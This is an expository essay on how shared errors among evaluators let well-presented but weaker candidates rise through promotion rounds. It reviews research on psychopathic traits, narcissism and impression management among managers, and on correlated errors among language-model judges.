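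Firms can also combine the two designs by carrying earlier scores forward and judging the remaining candidates on everything known so far. De Corte and colleagues' method, which extends earlier calculations by Cronbach and Gleser (1965), covers this case. Carrying scores forward usually makes better use of the evidence than ignoring earlier results, but presentation skill still affects every score.

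Cutting candidates in stages does less to create a negative correlation when each stage tests something different. Sackett and colleagues also selected half of the candidates in two steps, dropping the bottom quarter on one test and then the bottom third of the rest on the other. The correlation between the tests fell from 0.50 to 0.35, compared with 0.05 when they selected on the sum of the two scores. With two separate cuts, a high score on one test could not make up for failing the other. In the six-level firm, however, every judge sees a mixture of quality and presentation, so good presentation can make up for weak management at every stage. In the series of four cuts above, the correlation among survivors is about −0.61, close to the −0.67 from averaging.

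A series of cuts also does more to limit the effect of very large errors. When scores are averaged, one evaluator's enormous mistake in a candidate's favour can be enough to get him through, whereas in a series the same mistake gets him through one stage and he still has to pass the others.

### Where shared error comes from

Evaluators who watch the same interview are all affected by the same chance events, such as the candidate having a headache or getting a question he prepared for that morning. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 estimates of how closely interviewers agree, from studies with 32,428 people in total. The average agreement was 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for interviewers who met the candidate separately. Some of the gap may reflect other differences between the interviews. But the higher figure is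 not a sign of better interviewing, since four people in one room learn less about a candidate than four who meet him on different days.

Separate interviews correct for an interviewer's headache or a lucky question, but not for errors caused by the format. If all four interviewers ask the candidate to talk about his achievements for an hour, they will all favour people who are good at that. Using the same assessor again is worse. If a director sits on the board for three successive promotions and favours confident young men from his old regiment, his bias will affect all three decisions.

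When evaluators read earlier verdicts, chance errors in those verdicts spread to their own. Suppose that four evaluators see the candidate separately, but the last three read the first one's report and move their own scores halfway towards it. The first interview then determines 62.5% of the average instead of 25%, so a lucky first interview raises the average much more. The mean quality of the top 1% falls from 1.78 to 1.71. The four evaluators now reduce chance error only as much as about 2.3 evaluators who had read no earlier reports. Judges at the fifth or sixth level could find a file of such glowing reports very convincing, even though the reports are partly copied from earlier ones.

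When candidates choose their own evaluators, the evaluations share errors even if every evaluator is careful. Suppose two equally good managers each name the most favourable referee they know, but one has worked closely with ten people and the other with three. If referees' opinions vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, the most favourable of ten will overrate the manager by about 1.5 on average, and the most favourable of three by about 0.85. Asking for a second reference does not remove the advantage, since the manager with ten contacts also has a more favourable second choice.

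Employers can also share errors by using similar software. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and rated a subset by hand for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, but applying elsewhere does not help an applicant whom the models underrate for a bad reason.

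### Estimating how much evaluators share

Agreement between evaluators does not reveal whether they share the same errors. In the model, two evaluators' impressions have a correlation of 0.67, and the correlation would be exactly the same if presentation played no part and quality had twice the variance. A firm's evaluators could therefore agree closely while measuring the wrong thing.

To separate quality from shared error, the firm needs another measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to the interviewers' errors, such as how much a manager's subordinates produce over the next few years. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, in their original units. In the model, the covariance between two interviewers' impressions is 2, the variance of quality plus the variance of the shared error. The covariance between one interviewer's impression and the later measure is 1,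 the variance of quality alone. The difference of 1 is the variance of the shared error.

This fails if the later measure has the same weakness as the interviews. For example, if the manager is rated by a boss who sees them mostly in meetings, presentation skill will raise that rating too. Both covariances will be 2, and the firm will conclude that its interviewers share no errors. Benson and colleagues' manager value added would be much safer, but few jobs produce the sales records it depends on.

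The firm also usually has later results only for the people it promoted, and selection distorts the correlations among their scores. Sackett and colleagues give an example from Belgium, where medical and dental schools admitted about 30% of candidates on the basis of several tests. Among 1,787 admitted students, the correlation between science knowledge and cognitive ability was only 0.13. Correcting for selection on the combined score the schools had used raised it to 0.46. The usual, simpler correction, which assumes selection on a single test, raised it only to 0.16. A firm that keeps no record of how it scored candidates cannot make the better correction.

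Shared errors are easier to estimate among AI judges, language models that grade answers, because researchers can give them questions with known answers and see which ones each model gets wrong. Kohli gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Kohli also drew answers at random from the 100 people's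 responses and estimated that ten human judges would be equivalent to four to six independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose between pairs of answers. The judges were five models, each used with two prompting styles, and the paper estimated that together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A researcher who counted each vote as separate evidence would often be overconfident. In one comparison of better and worse answers, counting votes this way gave a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

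An average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions got worse. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find such groups and choose a voting method. When they chose the method this way on eight more datasets, the result was a simple majority vote every time, so the check may be more useful as a safeguard than as a way to improve results. A firm could do something similar by giving its interviews to managers whose long-term results it already knows, though the negative correlation among survivors would complicate the comparison.

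### Evaluators with different weaknesses

Suppose the firm replaces some of its interviewers with auditors, who never meet the candidate and judge him by his team's records. Auditors may overrate a manager who inherited a good team, but how well he talks doesn't affect them. Each auditor sees Q + R + e, where R is the auditors' shared error, with a variance of 1 and no relation to S.

The average of one interviewer and one auditor has a variance of 2, the same as the average of an unlimited number of interviewers. The pair therefore selects people with a mean quality of 1.88, as high as an unlimited panel of interviewers would achieve. The mean presentation skill of those chosen is 0.94, half what it would be with the unlimited panel. Two interviewers and two auditors raise mean quality to 2.01. For the six-level firm, combining different kinds of evaluation would mean basing some promotions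 on team results or subordinates' accounts instead of adding another meeting.

Evaluators need different weaknesses, and choosing evaluators with different names or from different organisations does not guarantee that. Among Kohli's judges, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from competing developers. The three models were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

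Adding a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The judges might all have interpreted the instructions too literally, learned similar habits in training or tended to avoid giving top marks, but the data were not enough to distinguish these explanations.

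Weaker judges can improve a panel if they make different errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and its majority vote became slightly more accurate. But the three most accurate models scored 93.3% on the same questions, against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%.

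The same trade-off appears in the model. Suppose that a firm has so many interviewers that only their shared error is left. It then adds a single check on past results, with errors that are independent of the interviewers' and have twice the spread of the shared error. If the check counts for a fifth of the final score, mean quality rises from 1.88 with interviews alone to 1.99. If it counts for half, mean quality falls to 1.78.

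## Psychopathic traits among managers: what has been measured

A person who presents well but manages badly can get past all of a manager's judges if they share a weakness for good presentation. People who make this argument about companies usually have psychopaths in mind. Since Hare's remark about the boardroom, psychologists have tried to count psychopaths among managers and find out whether promotion favours them.

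### What the checklist measures

Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items. A rater interviews the person, reads their records and scores each item 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it fits, so totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups. The interpersonal group covers charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, and the affective group covers a lack of remorse and empathy. The lifestyle group includes impulsiveness and irresponsibility, and the antisocial group includes poor self-control, delinquency and a varied criminal record.

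Babiak and colleagues reserve the word psychopath for people who score high on all four groups, over many years and in many settings. A boss who is only cold or manipulative does not qualify. The evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the usual threshold of 30 is a convention. Some researchers use 25 to identify a milder form.

Hare developed the checklist in prisons, drawing on an account of psychopathy that Hervey Cleckley wrote in the 1940s. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that the checklist therefore gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. He thought that some psychopaths never break the law. A high score also doesn't measure how dangerous somebody is. In a study that Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, trained raters scored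 the serial killers Ted Bundy and Jeffrey Dahmer at 34 and only 23 respectively.

### Eight high scorers in seven companies

Babiak rated 203 people for psychopathic traits while consulting for seven American companies and American branches of multinationals. The companies had chosen them all for management development programmes. Most were already managers, and 45 were professionals with no staff of their own. He based his ratings on company records and on his notes of meetings with the participants, their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, sometimes over as long as two years. He left out two items about criminal records that did not apply, and scaled up the scores on the remaining items to compensate.

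Four in five participants scored between 0 and 3, and the average was 3.6. But eight people, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more, including one manager who scored 34, the same as Ted Bundy. Only one other person scored 25 or more.

No large community study has used the full checklist, so Babiak and colleagues multiplied the managers' scores by 24/40 to convert them to the scale of a shorter version. On that scale, 3% of the managers reached the usual threshold of 18, compared with 0.2% of an American community sample. Since 30 × 24/40 is exactly 18, the 3% should match the 3.9% who scored 30 or more on the full checklist, and one of the two figures is probably slightly wrong. The managers' average score was lower than the community sample's, 2.17 against 2.67. Their scores were more spread out, so a larger share reached the threshold despite the lower average.

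Both rates rest on few cases. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 203 managers runs from about 2% to 7.6%, and the community figure of 0.2% is one person in 514. The samples also differed in their share of men, who made up about 78% of the managers and 38% of the community sample. Sanz-García and colleagues put the rate of psychopathy at 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women, so this difference could make the managers' rate about 1.4 times as high, but not fifteen times.

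The sample was not random either, because it included only companies willing to let a researcher see their records, and only people those companies thought worth investing in. Babiak did all the rating. He discussed some scores with Hare and another psychologist, but nobody rated the participants a second time to check whether the scores agreed.

Psychopathy scores did not rise with rank (the correlation was 0.02), as they should if each promotion favoured psychopathic people the way promotions in the six-level firm favour good talkers. Scores were also unrelated to whether a company had classed someone as "high potential", its label for the people it expects to rise furthest. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents, two were directors and two were supervisors or managers (4% or 5% of the participants at each of those levels). The paper lists none among the 21 presidents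 and chief executives.

This is weaker evidence against stage-by-stage enrichment than it seems. With 203 people, a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation between −0.12 and 0.16. The companies had also selected even the most junior participants as promising. If charm helped people get onto the programme, the juniors on it would be as charming as their seniors, and comparing ranks would miss the effect.

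The companies' own ratings fit the argument about screening much better. For about 140 of the participants, between five and ten people who worked with them had filled in anonymous forms about their strengths and weaknesses. High scorers tended to be rated better on communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27). They tended to be rated worse on teamwork (−0.71), management style (−0.49) and overall performance (−0.41), and these correlations were stronger. In most cases the participant's immediate boss had appraised overall performance. The high scorers got poor teamwork ratings even though participants had usually chosen who would fill in the forms.

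Shared error may account for part of the −0.71 correlation. Babiak based his checklist scores partly on conversations with the same sort of people who filled in the rating forms. A colleague with a grudge could have given a manager a low rating for teamwork and also complained to Babiak, raising the manager's checklist score. Grudges are unlikely to explain all of such a strong correlation.

If promotion had followed the appraisals, high scorers should have been scarce in senior posts. They were about as common there as lower down, so something seems to have made up for their bad appraisals. Babiak and colleagues think it was their skill at managing impressions, and they expect high scorers to keep rising to the top. Their data support a milder conclusion, that bad appraisals did not keep high scorers out of senior posts. The companies did put two high scorers on probation while Babiak was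 collecting data, and both responded with legal action. The companies also dismissed two people for poor performance, neither of whom had a high score.

### Why other studies report higher figures

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples of people outside prisons and clinics, totalling 11,497 people. They estimated that 12.9% of people in organisations were psychopaths, compared with 8.1% of university students and 1.9% of people in the community. The figure for organisations comes from only three samples, totalling 668 people, and its uncertainty range is 3.2% to 24.7%.

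One of the three organisational samples was Babiak's. The other two used self-report questionnaires, which tend to give much higher figures. Across all 16 samples, studies using the checklist or its short version found a rate of 1.2%, and studies using other methods found 5.4%. When the researchers analysed sample type and method together, the effect of sample type remained significant and the effect of method narrowly missed significance. But only one of the three organisational samples was assessed with the checklist, so the analysis had little data for separating the two effects.

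One of the questionnaire studies contradicts Babiak's result on rank. Spencer and Byrne (2016), in *Relationship between the extent of psychopathic features among corporate managers and subsequent employee job satisfaction*, studied 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency. They found more primary psychopathy (the callous and manipulative side of the syndrome rather than the impulsive side) among senior managers than among other staff, as enrichment predicts. However, only about 20 of the 204 were senior managers, and chance alone would typically shift the average of 20 people by a fifth of a standard deviation. Senior managers may also be more willing than junior ones to admit on a questionnaire that they are ruthless. Spencer and Byrne had expected the managers' staff to be less satisfied with their jobs, but the evidence was unclear.

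*Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) reported similar findings from two samples of executives, one drawn entirely from procurement, the department that does a company's buying. Psychopathy was significantly related to seniority, and psychopathic traits were more common than the few earlier studies of companies had reported.

The remaining sample in the 12.9% figure is the source of a famous statistic. In 2016 the popular science site ZME Science reported that as many as one in five chief executives might be psychopathic. According to Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*, the survey behind the claim covered 261 people who worked in purchasing and supply, of whom 55, or 21%, scored above a threshold. The survey therefore did not measure the rate among chief executives. Accounts of the sample also differ. ZME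 Science describes senior American professionals, Procurious describes a global survey, and Sanz-García and colleagues list the participants as members of an Australian organisation.

The threshold was also much lower than the checklist's. The questionnaire uses T scores, which are scaled so that a reference population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the survey counted anyone who scored 65 or more. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 7% of people score that high. If the reference population was a fair comparison, the buyers reached the threshold about three times as often as people in general. That is still a real difference, but "one in five" sounds alarming mainly because readers assume almost nobody outside prison would qualify.

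A journal retracted a paper containing the figure, a review of existing research by Fritzon and Brooks. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, reports Fritzon's explanation that she meant to paraphrase Brooks's dissertation but accidentally paraphrased one by another student that she had been examining. The journal's notice does not give a reason, and nothing in this account suggests that the survey data were faulty. The survey seems to come from a separate chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, about developing a personality questionnaire for companies. The problem with "one in five executives" is that the survey did not cover executives in general or use the usual threshold.

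### Psychopathic traits and becoming a leader

Counting the psychopaths in a company does not show how they got there. A more direct approach is to ask whether people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to become leaders (leadership emergence) and whether they then lead well (effectiveness). *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples on these questions. Psychopathic traits had a weak positive correlation with emergence, a weak negative one with effectiveness, and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers.

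The gap between emergence and effectiveness is in the direction that the claim about screening predicts, and there is a similar gap for narcissism. The gap is small, though, and Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths." *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits consistently performed worse at their jobs, which agrees with the appraisals in Babiak's companies.

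Among men, psychopathic traits were weakly correlated with both becoming a leader and being an effective one. Among women, they were almost unrelated to becoming a leader and were correlated with being less effective. Landay and Harms, writing for a general audience, conclude that people sometimes reward men for behaviour they punish in women, and that firms are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. They also found signs that a moderate level of these traits might suit a leader best, since a little boldness helps with hard decisions, so a firm that removed everyone with any such trait might lose some good managers.

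A weak link could still matter if it applied again at every promotion. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with the impression candidates make, and the rest of that impression varies independently from one promotion to the next. In each of six rounds, the firm promotes the fifth of its candidates who make the best impression. Each round raises the average level of the trait by only 0.14 standard deviations, but after six rounds, people with trait levels in the top 2.3% of the original recruits make up about 11% of those left.

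If the weak correlation instead describes the whole climb from recruit to leader, it already includes the compounding. An average over 92 samples cannot show which is the case. The hypothetical firm would also be hard to tell apart from Babiak's companies, because compounding on this scale would produce a correlation of roughly 0.14 between the trait and rank across his four main grades of manager. That is just inside the range of uncertainty around the 0.02 he found.

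### Four explanations for an excess

Even if managers score higher on psychopathic traits than other people, evaluators may not be responsible. The difference could come from measurement, from who enters the career and stays in it, or from the effects of power on people. Measurement clearly explains some of it, since prevalence estimates for managers and professionals range from 3.9% to 21% depending on the test, the threshold and the job. The other explanations predict different patterns.

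| Explanation | Among people starting the career | From junior to senior posts | Same person before and after promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators favour the traits | No excess | Grows with each promotion | No change |
| Such people choose the career or stay in it | Excess already present | Much the same throughout, unless others keep leaving | No change |
| Power changes people | No excess | Grows with each promotion | Scores rise |

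Babiak's flat pattern across ranks looks most like an excess that was there from the start. Sanz-García and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a study in which business students scored higher than psychology students on all four parts of a psychopathy questionnaire before any employer had promoted them. The 8.1% rate among students seems to support this too, but all seven student samples relied on questionnaires, so the method of measurement may explain much of that rate.

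The same review cites an online survey by Kevin Dutton in which chief executives, lawyers and salespeople were among the ten most psychopathic occupations in Britain, with nurses and charity workers among the ten least. That could reflect promotion or choice of career. Promotion doesn't explain some of the other rankings well, though, since priests and chefs were also in the top ten and accountants were in the bottom ten.

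People high in psychopathic traits can also become more common in a firm because others leave. Research by Hurst at Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business suggests that abusive bosses may drive away staff low in primary psychopathy and keep those high in it. Hurst adds that the firm's staff engagement scores might then rise. Those who stayed would also be better placed for promotion, although no evaluator had preferred them.

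Power may bring out behaviour that was not visible before. *Cheating at the Top* cites research in which students who cared most about getting their fair share used power selfishly, while those who cared about other people's needs did not. Its own conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that "Trait Dominance Explains Dishonesty More Consistently Than Social Power." A manager who is considerate only while he needs his judges' approval will seem corrupted by power after his last promotion, although his dispositions never changed. In that case, the promotions selected an insincere candidate, who stopped pretending once he no longer needed approval.

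To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure personality before people start work and follow them up years later. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They ran two studies, of 457 and 214 people who had filled in personality questionnaires as students at American universities. About 14 years later, the researchers asked them how much power they had at work, including their rank, control over subordinates and influence over decisions. In the second study, they also asked colleagues about each person's influence.

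They examined disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, callous and selfish, which overlaps with psychopathy but is much more common. It did not predict power in either study. A person one standard deviation more disagreeable than another ended up, on average, with 0.045 standard deviations more power in one study and 0.020 in the other. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, although the margin of error in the larger study included an effect as large as 0.14. Disagreeable people had no clear advantage even in firms with a combative culture.

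The second study suggests why. Colleagues rated how each person behaved. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The two effects in the statistical model were +0.11 and −0.16, so they roughly cancelled. Babiak's high scorers, who were rated well for communication and badly for teamwork, may have stayed level with everyone else for a similar reason. In that case, a firm that stopped paying attention to teamwork would remove what was holding them back.

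Anderson and colleagues suggest that powerful jerks may have become jerks after gaining power. Their results offer little support for this. They measured personality again when they measured power, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power made people more disagreeable, the two should have been related by then, at least on a questionnaire. Checklist scores would be even less likely to rise with a promotion, because some of the items concern childhood and adolescence.

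We can learn little about psychopaths as such from these studies. Checklist studies put the rate of psychopathy in the general population at 1.2%. At that rate, the larger study would have included about five psychopaths, too few to show up in an average. Only about a third of the people who received the researchers' emails in that study took part. Their personality scores were similar to those of people who did not, but anyone whose career had ended in disgrace might well have ignored the invitation. In the second study, participants also supplied the names of the colleagues who rated them.

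The trait that did predict power was extraversion, with an effect of about 0.25 in both studies. Anderson and colleagues describe extraverts as sociable, energetic and assertive, much like the good talkers in the six-level firm. Colleagues rated extraverts as more competent and helpful, as well as more politically skilled, so they may have deserved their promotions, or their colleagues may have been impressed by the same things as the judges. The first study also had the university grades of 317 participants, its one measure of ability that did not depend on impressions at work. Grades did not predict power, and the estimated effect was, if anything, slightly negative. However, everyone in the study had got into a selective university, so their abilities probably varied too little for grades to be a fair test.

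## Impression management in hiring, leadership and parole decisions

Psychopathic traits are an indirect sign of impression management, since a callous manager may not try to charm anyone. Other researchers have measured impression management itself, or a trait much closer to it, and compared it with the ratings people received and how they did afterwards.

Such comparisons may not be evidence against evaluators. Managers have to run meetings, calm angry customers and persuade people who don't report to them, so an evaluator who rewards social skill may be rewarding skill at the job. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues describe this view in *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?* and add that employers may expect candidates to present themselves favourably.

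Later performance can test the objection. Suppose an interviewer rates every candidate, and the firm records how well each of them works. If the interviewer gave charm the right weight, candidates with the same rating should do equally well on average, however charming they are. In terms of correlations, this requires

correlation of charm with performance = correlation of charm with rating × correlation of rating with performance

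If charm's correlation with performance is smaller than its correlation with ratings multiplied by the ratings' correlation with performance, charming candidates do worse than their ratings suggest, and the interviewer has over-rewarded charm. For example, if charm has a correlation of 0.5 with ratings, and ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with performance, charm needs a correlation of 0.2 with performance to justify its influence on ratings. If the correlation is positive but below 0.2, charm is of some use in the job but counts for too much in the ratings.

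### Job interviews

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) combined earlier studies of candidates' appearance, impression management, and verbal and nonverbal behaviour. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) reports that, in that analysis, impression management correlated 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with job performance ratings.

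The drop from 0.47 to 0.15 doesn't establish that interviewers are falling for charm, though it looks that way. Job performance depends on many things that no interviewer can see, so most traits that interviewers respond to will be more closely related to their ratings than to later work. If interview ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with performance, a correlation of 0.15 (0.47 × 0.32) between impression management and performance would be exactly enough to justify its influence on ratings. The figures would show that interviewers over-reward impression management only if their ratings predicted performance better than that.

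The two figures also measure different behaviour. Ingold and colleagues point out that the link with job performance is based on how employees manage impressions at work. Nobody had followed candidates from the interview into the job to see whether those who promoted themselves did well.

Peck and Levashina combined 18 articles with 8,635 people and got a different result, with correlations of 0.22 for interviews and 0.24 for job performance. But about three-quarters of the people in the job performance analysis came from a single sample. When Peck and Levashina counted only ratings by the person whom the candidate or employee was trying to impress, which excluded that sample, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.16. They also separated self-focused tactics, such as self-promotion, from tactics focused on the other person, such as flattery, favours and agreeing with that person's opinions.

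| Tactics | Correlation with the interviewer's rating | Correlation with the supervisor's rating of job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on oneself | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Focused on the other person | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| All | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Self-promotion works on strangers, but a supervisor has already seen the employee's work and has less use for the employee's own account of it. The 0.09 for self-promotion to supervisors is indistinguishable from zero. Flattery seems to work at least as well on supervisors as on interviewers, though the 0.28 comes from only 388 people. This weakens the objection, because later performance is usually measured by supervisors' ratings, which flattery can also distort.

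Ingold and colleagues came closer to a proper test. They put people who already had jobs through a simulated selection process, with an interview and a personality test, and asked their supervisors to rate how well they worked. Impression management in the interview was unrelated to the supervisors' ratings, so an interviewer who rewarded it would have given it too much weight. The objection therefore fails in this case. The evidence is limited because no job was at stake and the supervisors were rating people in the jobs they already held.

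Ingold and colleagues also cite a result that favours the objection. Kleinmann and Klehe (2011) found that interviewees who promoted themselves did better in an assessment centre, where candidates carry out simulated work tasks while assessors watch. But the interviewees knew they were being judged in the assessment centre too. Melchers, Ingold and colleagues, in a chapter on employment interviews, say there is only limited evidence on whether self-presentation makes interviews worse at predicting performance.

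One way for firms to reduce the influence of impression management is to use structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers against a fixed standard. Barrick and colleagues found that self-presentation had most effect in unstructured interviews. However, a 2014 review by Levashina and others, cited by Peck and Levashina, found that ratings in structured interviews still correlated with self-promotion (0.26) and with tactics focused on the interviewer (0.13). Peck and Levashina found similar correlations for interviews in general (0.24 and 0.17), although the two reviews corrected for measurement error in different ways.

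Having one person ask the questions and another rate the answers may help more. The correlation between ratings and impression management fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when a third party observed the interview and rated the candidate. Peck and Levashina suggest that an interviewer who has to ask questions, keep up the conversation and judge the answers has little attention left for telling substance from presentation. The judges in the six-level firm would have the same difficulty.

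Candidates probably get better at impression management with practice. It correlated at 0.36 with interview ratings among people already in the labour market and at 0.15 among students, although the two groups used it about equally often. Peck and Levashina take this difference as a sign that impression management is a learned skill.

### Candidates who lie in interviews

Interviewers reward self-promotion but do not seem to reward lying. Swider, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Managing and Creating an Image in the Interview*, found that self-promotion correlated at 0.20 with candidates' scores at the end of the interview. The correlation was −0.11 for slight image creation, a mild form of faking, and −0.19 for extensive image creation. *The Relation Between Deceptive Impression Management and Employment Interview Ratings*, which combined many such studies, reports that on average deception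 was "effectively unrelated" to ratings.

This counts against the claim that interviews fill firms with insincere people. People who invent their experience gain nothing on average. Honest self-promoters do gain, which may still be bad for the firm if self-promotion is no use in the job. But an average can hide a mixture, like the one in the example with three types of candidate, so a correlation of about zero in a single interview is compatible with a small group of good liars doing very well over several. Testing this would require following the same liars through a series of interviews.

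Swider and colleagues found that candidates who thought the interviewer had judged them weaker during the opening small talk used all three tactics more effectively. These candidates may have had more to gain, or they may have been better at reading the interviewer.

### Personality tests

A written personality test has no interviewer, but candidates can still choose the answers they think an employer wants. Psychologists often give people the same test twice, once as applicants and once purely for research, and treat the difference between the scores as faking.

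Faking changes how candidates rank when some inflate their scores more than others. Ingold and colleagues cite Rosse and others (1998) for evidence that this happens, and Griffith and others (2007) for evidence that people with inflated scores are more common among high scorers. As with the manipulators in the Goodhart example, their share should grow as the employer becomes more selective. If 30% of applicants raise their scores by half a standard deviation and the rest answer honestly, the fakers make up 38% of the top half of applicants, 50% of the top tenth and 62% of the top hundredth.

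Even so, this may not harm the employer. In Ingold and colleagues' simulated selection process, people who faked more on the personality test had better ratings from their supervisors. This is the best support for the objection in any of these studies. A plausible explanation is that faking a test well requires working out which qualities the job requires and which questions measure them, and someone who can do that may also understand what a supervisor needs. Interviews also require acting ability, which may be less useful on the job.

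Other studies that Ingold and colleagues cite disagree. Blickle and others (2009) found that applicants' personality scores were more closely related to several measures of job performance than the honest scores of a separate group. Hough (1998) found that rejecting applicants with suspiciously virtuous answers, or adjusting their scores, did not change how well the test predicted performance. But Peterson and others (2011) found that faking made conscientiousness scores worse at predicting harmful behaviour at work, because people who faked more also reported more of that behaviour.

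These results could all be correct, because they concern different kinds of later performance. A supervisor sees an employee's output and how he treats superiors, but may not see him shirk or steal. An employee who gives the answers people want could easily earn a good rating while behaving badly out of sight. An employer who checked only supervisors' ratings would then conclude that faking was harmless.

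People who managed impressions in the interview also tended to fake on the personality test. A firm that adds such a test to its interviews as an independent check may therefore give the same candidates a second advantage.

### Narcissism

Narcissism that falls short of a disorder involves self-importance, a craving for admiration and a lack of concern for others. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) compared how it relates to leadership emergence and to leadership effectiveness. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.16 with emergence across 18 samples (3,131 people) and 0.03 with effectiveness across 32 samples (5,593 people), and the second figure was indistinguishable from zero. Narcissists are therefore somewhat more likely to be picked as leaders but are no more effective on average, so the objection fails for narcissism itself.

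Extraversion explains the link between narcissism and leadership emergence. Narcissism correlated 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlated 0.33 with emergence. If groups cared only about extraversion, narcissism would correlate 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18 with emergence, slightly more than the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found. An equally extraverted person who is not a narcissist is just as likely to become a leader. Groups are choosing outgoing and assertive people, and a disproportionate number of those people are narcissists. Groups may well be right to want extraverts for jobs that consist largely of dealing with people.

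Narcissists' advantage in emerging as leaders seems to be largest among strangers. The correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, although the difference could be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues describe a study by Paulhus (1998) in which groups met for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold.

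In that study the same people did the judging every time, so the narcissists lost their early appeal. A manager who rises through a large firm may face a new panel at each level and can make a new first impression each time. Training the judges is not a reliable defence either. In a study of managers by Brunell and others (2008), even independent experts with at least 20 hours of training in rating people saw narcissists emerge as leaders of a group discussion.

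Most of the evidence on leadership emergence comes from undergraduates in group exercises, where its correlation with narcissism was 0.17. Those exercises are quite different from competing for a promotion. Among working adults the correlation was 0.12, from six samples. The figures for leadership effectiveness come mostly from people in work, but most are based on ratings, and the correlation with narcissism depends on who did the rating. It was 0.29 when people rated their own leadership, 0.04 when supervisors rated it and 0.02 when peers did. For subordinates' ratings it was 0.12, which suggests that subordinates don't always see through a narcissistic boss.

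A correlation near zero could also arise if leaders do best with moderate narcissism. Grijalva and colleagues examined six samples with 1,713 working adults and found that moderately narcissistic leaders tended to get better ratings than those with very little or a great deal of narcissism. The effect was tiny, and it was statistically significant in only two of the six individual samples. If it is real, a firm would gain from the first few promotions that favoured narcissists and lose from later ones that did the same.

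### Self-monitoring

Self-monitoring is the tendency to read a situation and adjust one's behaviour to suit it. Psychologists have called people who do this a lot chameleons. Self-monitoring is closer to impression management than narcissism is, and it is more obviously a useful skill for managers, since a manager who notices how staff are reacting can respond to them.

Across 25 samples with 3,355 people, self-monitoring has a correlation of 0.17 with leadership emergence, almost the same as for narcissism. Unlike narcissism, it also has a small positive correlation with effectiveness, 0.12 across another 25 samples. This gives the objection little support, because the correlation depends on who rates the leader. It is 0.22 when leaders rate themselves, but 0.07 when supervisors rate them and 0.03 when subordinates do, and neither of the last two is distinguishable from zero.

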